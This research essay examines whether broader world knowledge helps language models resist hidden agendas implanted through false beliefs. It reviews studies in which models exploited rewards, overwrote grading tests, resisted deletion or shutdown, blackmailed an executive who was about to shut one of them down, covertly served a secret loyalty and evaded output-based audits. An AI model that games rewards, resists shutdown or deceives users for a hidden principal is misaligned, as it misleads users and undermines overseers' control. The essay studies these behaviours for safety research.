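*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that it is hard to establish what a language model believes, and that the evidence may sometimes fit more than one answer. The paper says that questioning a model in several wordings is often enough to learn what it believes in a given context, but not when the model may be sustaining a lie. It argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper treats a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. Observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they have a good idea of what it wants. But a language model's aims are as uncertain as its beliefs, so several combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. A model that insists cakes should be baked at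 450°F might believe it, or might be aiming to give the answer that its training rewarded.

A model's apparent beliefs also change with context. When the researchers told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. In scenarios that read more like fiction, Gemini nearly always dropped its assigned identity when they told it to stop role-playing. The Qwen prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the more fictional prompts seem only to have given it a role.

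The difficulty remains when researchers examine activations. To check that a probe detects disbelief, they need examples in which a model asserts something it disbelieves, and they need some other method to identify those examples. There may also be no single internal feature for a probe to detect. The paper compares this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might choose each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, without any internal representation of a discovered attack.

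This is a good reason not to treat any one measure as decisive, but the measures are still useful. If a model's old knowledge reasserts itself, its behaviour will change, so researchers can check whether the claims that look false internally are the ones the model later gives up. Probes often classify egregious claims as false, and the model often gives those claims up under criticism. An adversarial probe also classifies subtle claims as false, but the model mostly maintains them when criticised. The internal difference may not affect what the model says, or researchers may not have tried the right kind of pressure.

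There is little evidence on whether larger models retain more of the truth internally. Sturgeon and colleagues found that character training raised probe scores for false statements by 0.12 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.09 in Qwen 3 8B, and that training on bad medical advice raised them by 0.28 and 0.15 respectively. The larger model changed more in both cases, the opposite of what one would expect if greater knowledge preserved the truth, but the two models belong to different families and neither had gone through SDF. Slocum and colleagues ran their adversarial probes only on Llama 3.1 8B, to save computing resources, so the test most likely to reveal surviving knowledge has not been tried on a model with much more knowledge.

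## Which false beliefs a hidden agenda would need

World knowledge can protect a model from a hidden agenda only if the agenda rests on claims that this knowledge could contradict. Most of the claims researchers have implanted concern science, history or public events, because researchers need to know the truth to score the answers. Someone who trained an agenda into a model would not be limited to these subjects. The shopping assistant might avoid the rival's toasters because of a false belief about how toasters work, about last month's news, about what happened inside the rival's factory, or about its own purpose. The experiments cover these possibilities very unevenly.

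### Claims about facts, news and private matters

A claim that steel casings catch fire at toasting temperature would contradict much of what the assistant knows about metals and kitchens. The SDF experiments apply most directly to general claims like this one. They suggest that the assistant's knowledge would make belief in such a blatant falsehood fragile but would do little to weaken belief in a plausible technical error, such as a claim that a common coating on heating elements breaks down after a year.

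If the false claim is that the rival recalled its toasters last month, the date of the model's training text matters more than the model's ability. A model whose training text ends before that month has read nothing about it. Slocum and colleagues found high belief in claims of this kind, though partly because the model already favoured them before fine-tuning. A successor with newer training text might notice that it had never read about a recall.

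How much that absence should count depends on the claim. Let r be the probability that the model would have read a report if the claim were true, and suppose that nobody would report it if it were false. Having read no report then multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 − r. A national recall would almost certainly make the news, so r might be 0.98 for a model with recent training text, and the odds would fall to a fiftieth of their previous value. If the recall happened after the model's cutoff, r is zero and the odds don't change.

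Now suppose the assistant has been trained to believe that the rival's engineers hid a failed safety test. Few such secrets come out, so r might be 0.02, and the odds would fall by only 2%. Reading more wouldn't do much to help the assistant reject the claim, because nobody has published anything about it. General knowledge might even make the claim more believable, since a well-informed model knows that Volkswagen hid its cars' diesel emissions from regulators for years.

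None of the four classes of claim used in the experiments covers private matters. After-cutoff claims come closest because, like private claims, they contradict no report the model has read. But the model often favoured after-cutoff claims even before fine-tuning, which may not be true of a secret. Knowledge probably gives little protection against private claims, but this is an inference from the results for the other classes.

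### Claims about the model itself

The assistant might instead have learned that its developer built it to steer shoppers away from the rival. A model's pretraining text can't describe how that model turned out, because the text was written before the model was trained. The text may describe earlier models, and later training may teach the model something about itself, but the model still has far less evidence for checking a claim about its own purpose than for checking a claim about gravity.

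Hu and colleagues tested whether a model behaves the way its training documents describe it. They wrote one set of documents about a world where Claude always exploits flaws in its rewards and another about a world where it never does. Neither set included examples of the behaviour. They trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to exploit the scoring.

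| Model | What the researchers counted | Before training | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in an internal series | Exploiting the reward | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | Exploiting the reward | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest in an internal series | Reasoning about how to maximise reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku | Reasoning about how to maximise reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

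Training on the "always" documents roughly doubled the rate at which the model exploited the reward, but the rate stayed far below the near-constant exploitation the documents described. The training used about 150 million tokens, more than seven times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for a single false claim.

Larger models were no more resistant to these documents. After training on the "always" documents, reasoning about reward increased more in larger models than in smaller ones. The change in exploitation was less regular, and one of the larger models showed no increase. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviour, such as deception and overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, but left small increases in milder kinds. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful, which suppressed the reasoning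 about reward, and then rewarded them for exploiting flaws. This reasoning became much more common in the models trained on the "always" documents, so the helpfulness training had not fully removed the documents' effect.

Unlike other false claims, a false claim about a model's own conduct can become truer when the model believes it. "Claude exploits its rewards" became a more accurate description of these models after training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it.

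*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the closest published case to an agenda built on false beliefs. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model invented claims that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, favour certain odd habits. They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed preferences, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. The false claims therefore guided how the model pursued its aim in new situations, but the aim itself came partly from direct training. Outsiders have few ways to check what a company's reward model prefers, so these claims resemble the private ones about the rival's factory.

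Some questions about a model's nature have no factual answer. For example, "I" could refer to the model's weights, the process now running, or the whole family of models it belongs to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short question-and-answer pairs that asserted one of these answers, after filtering out anything that expressed a preference, intention or value. They then asked the models to approve or reject various changes.

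| What the model learned that it was | Proposed change | Rise in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Delete every copy of those weights | 45 |
| The running process | End the process and start a new one | 52 |
| Its model family | Retire the whole series | 27 |
| Its goal | Replace the goal | 8 |
| Its preferences | Replace the preferences | 24 |

Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 combinations in which the proposed change would end something other than what the model identified with, so the models didn't become more protective in general. Models that identified with something copyable also became more willing to let an identical copy replace them. World knowledge is no defence here because no fact about the world determines what "I" means. The models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios, so the results show a change in stated preferences. Hao and Ho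 did not test whether the models would act on those preferences.

Sutradhar and Roger report weaker effects when a claim about the model's situation is in the prompt. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to treat claims in a tagged slot as true, then placed it in a fictional company where it could blackmail the executive who was about to shut it down. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim and in 8 of 120 when the slot contained a claim that the situation was real, which is no clear change. They also tested a goal of putting business results above ethics. Blackmail rose from 11 of 60 runs to 23 when the goal was an instruction in the system prompt, but only to 14 when the slot contained the goal as a fact about the model. This suggests that a model can accept a statement about what it wants without coming to want it, though this model may never have accepted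 the statement.

### Whether an agenda's beliefs have to fit together

So far the assistant has needed only one false belief, but a more ambitious agenda might need many. To keep customers away from the rival for years, the assistant might have to believe that the rival's toasters are faulty, that the rival knows, that regulators have missed the fault, that independent reviewers are unreliable, and that the favoured maker's toasters don't share the problem. The protective view is most likely to hold for agendas like this, even if it is wrong about single claims, because each belief has its own consequences and must also agree with all the others. Five claims make 10 pairs that could conflict, and 20 claims make 190.

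Suppose a hidden agenda depends on n false claims and fails if the model rejects any one of them. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of surviving comparison with what the model knows, the chance that all survive is 0.9ⁿ, or 59% for five claims and 12% for 20. A better-informed model would be more likely to reject each claim, and the difference would compound. If each claim had an 80% chance of surviving, the figures would be 33% and 1%.

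The claims probably aren't independent, though. A model that believes reviewers are unreliable can dismiss a good review of the rival's toasters, so one false belief can protect another. SDF models did something similar in debates, where they drew on other details of the invented world. An agenda can also survive the loss of one belief. An assistant that stopped distrusting regulators might still warn customers about the thermostat.

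Long use gives contradictions more chances to appear, but the model doesn't accumulate them. If one conversation in 1,000 exposed a contradiction the assistant couldn't explain away, an assistant handling 10,000 conversations a day for a shop would meet about ten. It would still begin the next conversation with its belief intact, because talking to customers doesn't change its weights. People reading customers' complaints would be more likely than the model to work out that something was wrong. That might change if the assistant kept a memory of past conversations or its developer trained it on them.

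Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated factual beliefs, and that many safety applications may need beliefs about values or larger systems of interconnected beliefs. Each of their universe contexts contains several claims that support one another, but only within a single story. They also implanted 20 false claims together in one small model, but those claims were unrelated.

Models seem to struggle to keep even one invented world consistent. Sutradhar and Roger tried to teach a model using other models that had each gone through SDF on a single false claim. They found that most of the teaching models couldn't maintain a consistent version of the world in which their claim was true, though they give no figures and worked mainly with small models. In one transcript, a model had accepted the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Asked why Apple's own history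 gives 1976 and California, it answered that this was due to a rebranding in 2006, then mentioned a logo designed in 1977 for "the original Apple Computer", which would make the logo 18 years older than the company.

A more capable model would be more likely to know about the logo, but it might also be better at leaving it out or inventing an explanation that fits. Greater knowledge means more facts that contradict the false belief, and better reasoning makes it easier both to notice those contradictions and to explain them away. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

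A model can also fail to apply an interconnected system that contradicts nothing it knows. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about an invented trading world, where a charter of seven linked rules determines which crew gets each voyage, and then on examples that required only five of the rules. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, applied the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version not trained on the documents. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped both models, the larger one more, but neither reliably applied the whole system. These were rules rather than facts, so the result is only a rough guide to how well a model would apply a large set of false beliefs.

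### An agenda without false beliefs

The main objection to treating knowledge as a defence is that a hidden agenda may not need any false beliefs. A trainer could give the assistant a preference for one maker's products even if it knew that the rival's toasters were safe, because facts about toasters can't contradict a preference.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* sets out a research agenda on a version of this problem. A secretly loyal model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called its principal. It has to work out what would serve its principal in each new situation, unlike an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger sets off an action the attacker chose in advance. The model therefore needs beliefs about who its principal is, what the principal wants and how the world works, all of which can be true.

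Greater capability could therefore make such an agenda more effective. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will. A trained loyalty might still generalise in unintended ways, but the post finds little evidence that this will be much of an obstacle. A loyalty added partway through training would also have to survive the rest of training. Neither difficulty depends on the model having false beliefs. Researchers have already built simple examples of secretly loyal models that evade audits based only on a model's outputs.

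True beliefs can even produce something like loyalty by accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and came from the model knowing who had made it. That knowledge was correct, so a better-informed model would have had it too.

Direct training also seems to shape behaviour more reliably than documents do. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, from Google DeepMind, found that early document-trained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, whereas training on example conversations instilled the traits robustly. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit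 led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often.

Training on documents works better in some other work on values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one model on documents about compassion towards animals and another on instructions with example answers. The first model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the second scored 40%. The effect of the documents also survived further fine-tuning better. The further fine-tuning may simply have opposed the documents less directly than the profit examples opposed the charter. Both studies concern values, one of the kinds of belief that Slocum and colleagues did not test, and the outcome of neither study depended on whether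 the model knew facts that contradicted what it was learning.

A false belief still lets the assistant warn customers sincerely, which a bare preference doesn't. An assistant that knows the toasters are safe has to lie or mislead by choosing what to mention, which conflicts with its training to be honest. Stronger world knowledge could make the belief that the toasters are dangerous harder to sustain, pushing the agenda towards relying on a preference alone. The assistant's honesty would then matter more than its knowledge of toasters, and nobody has tested whether models that know more about the world are also harder to train into dishonesty.
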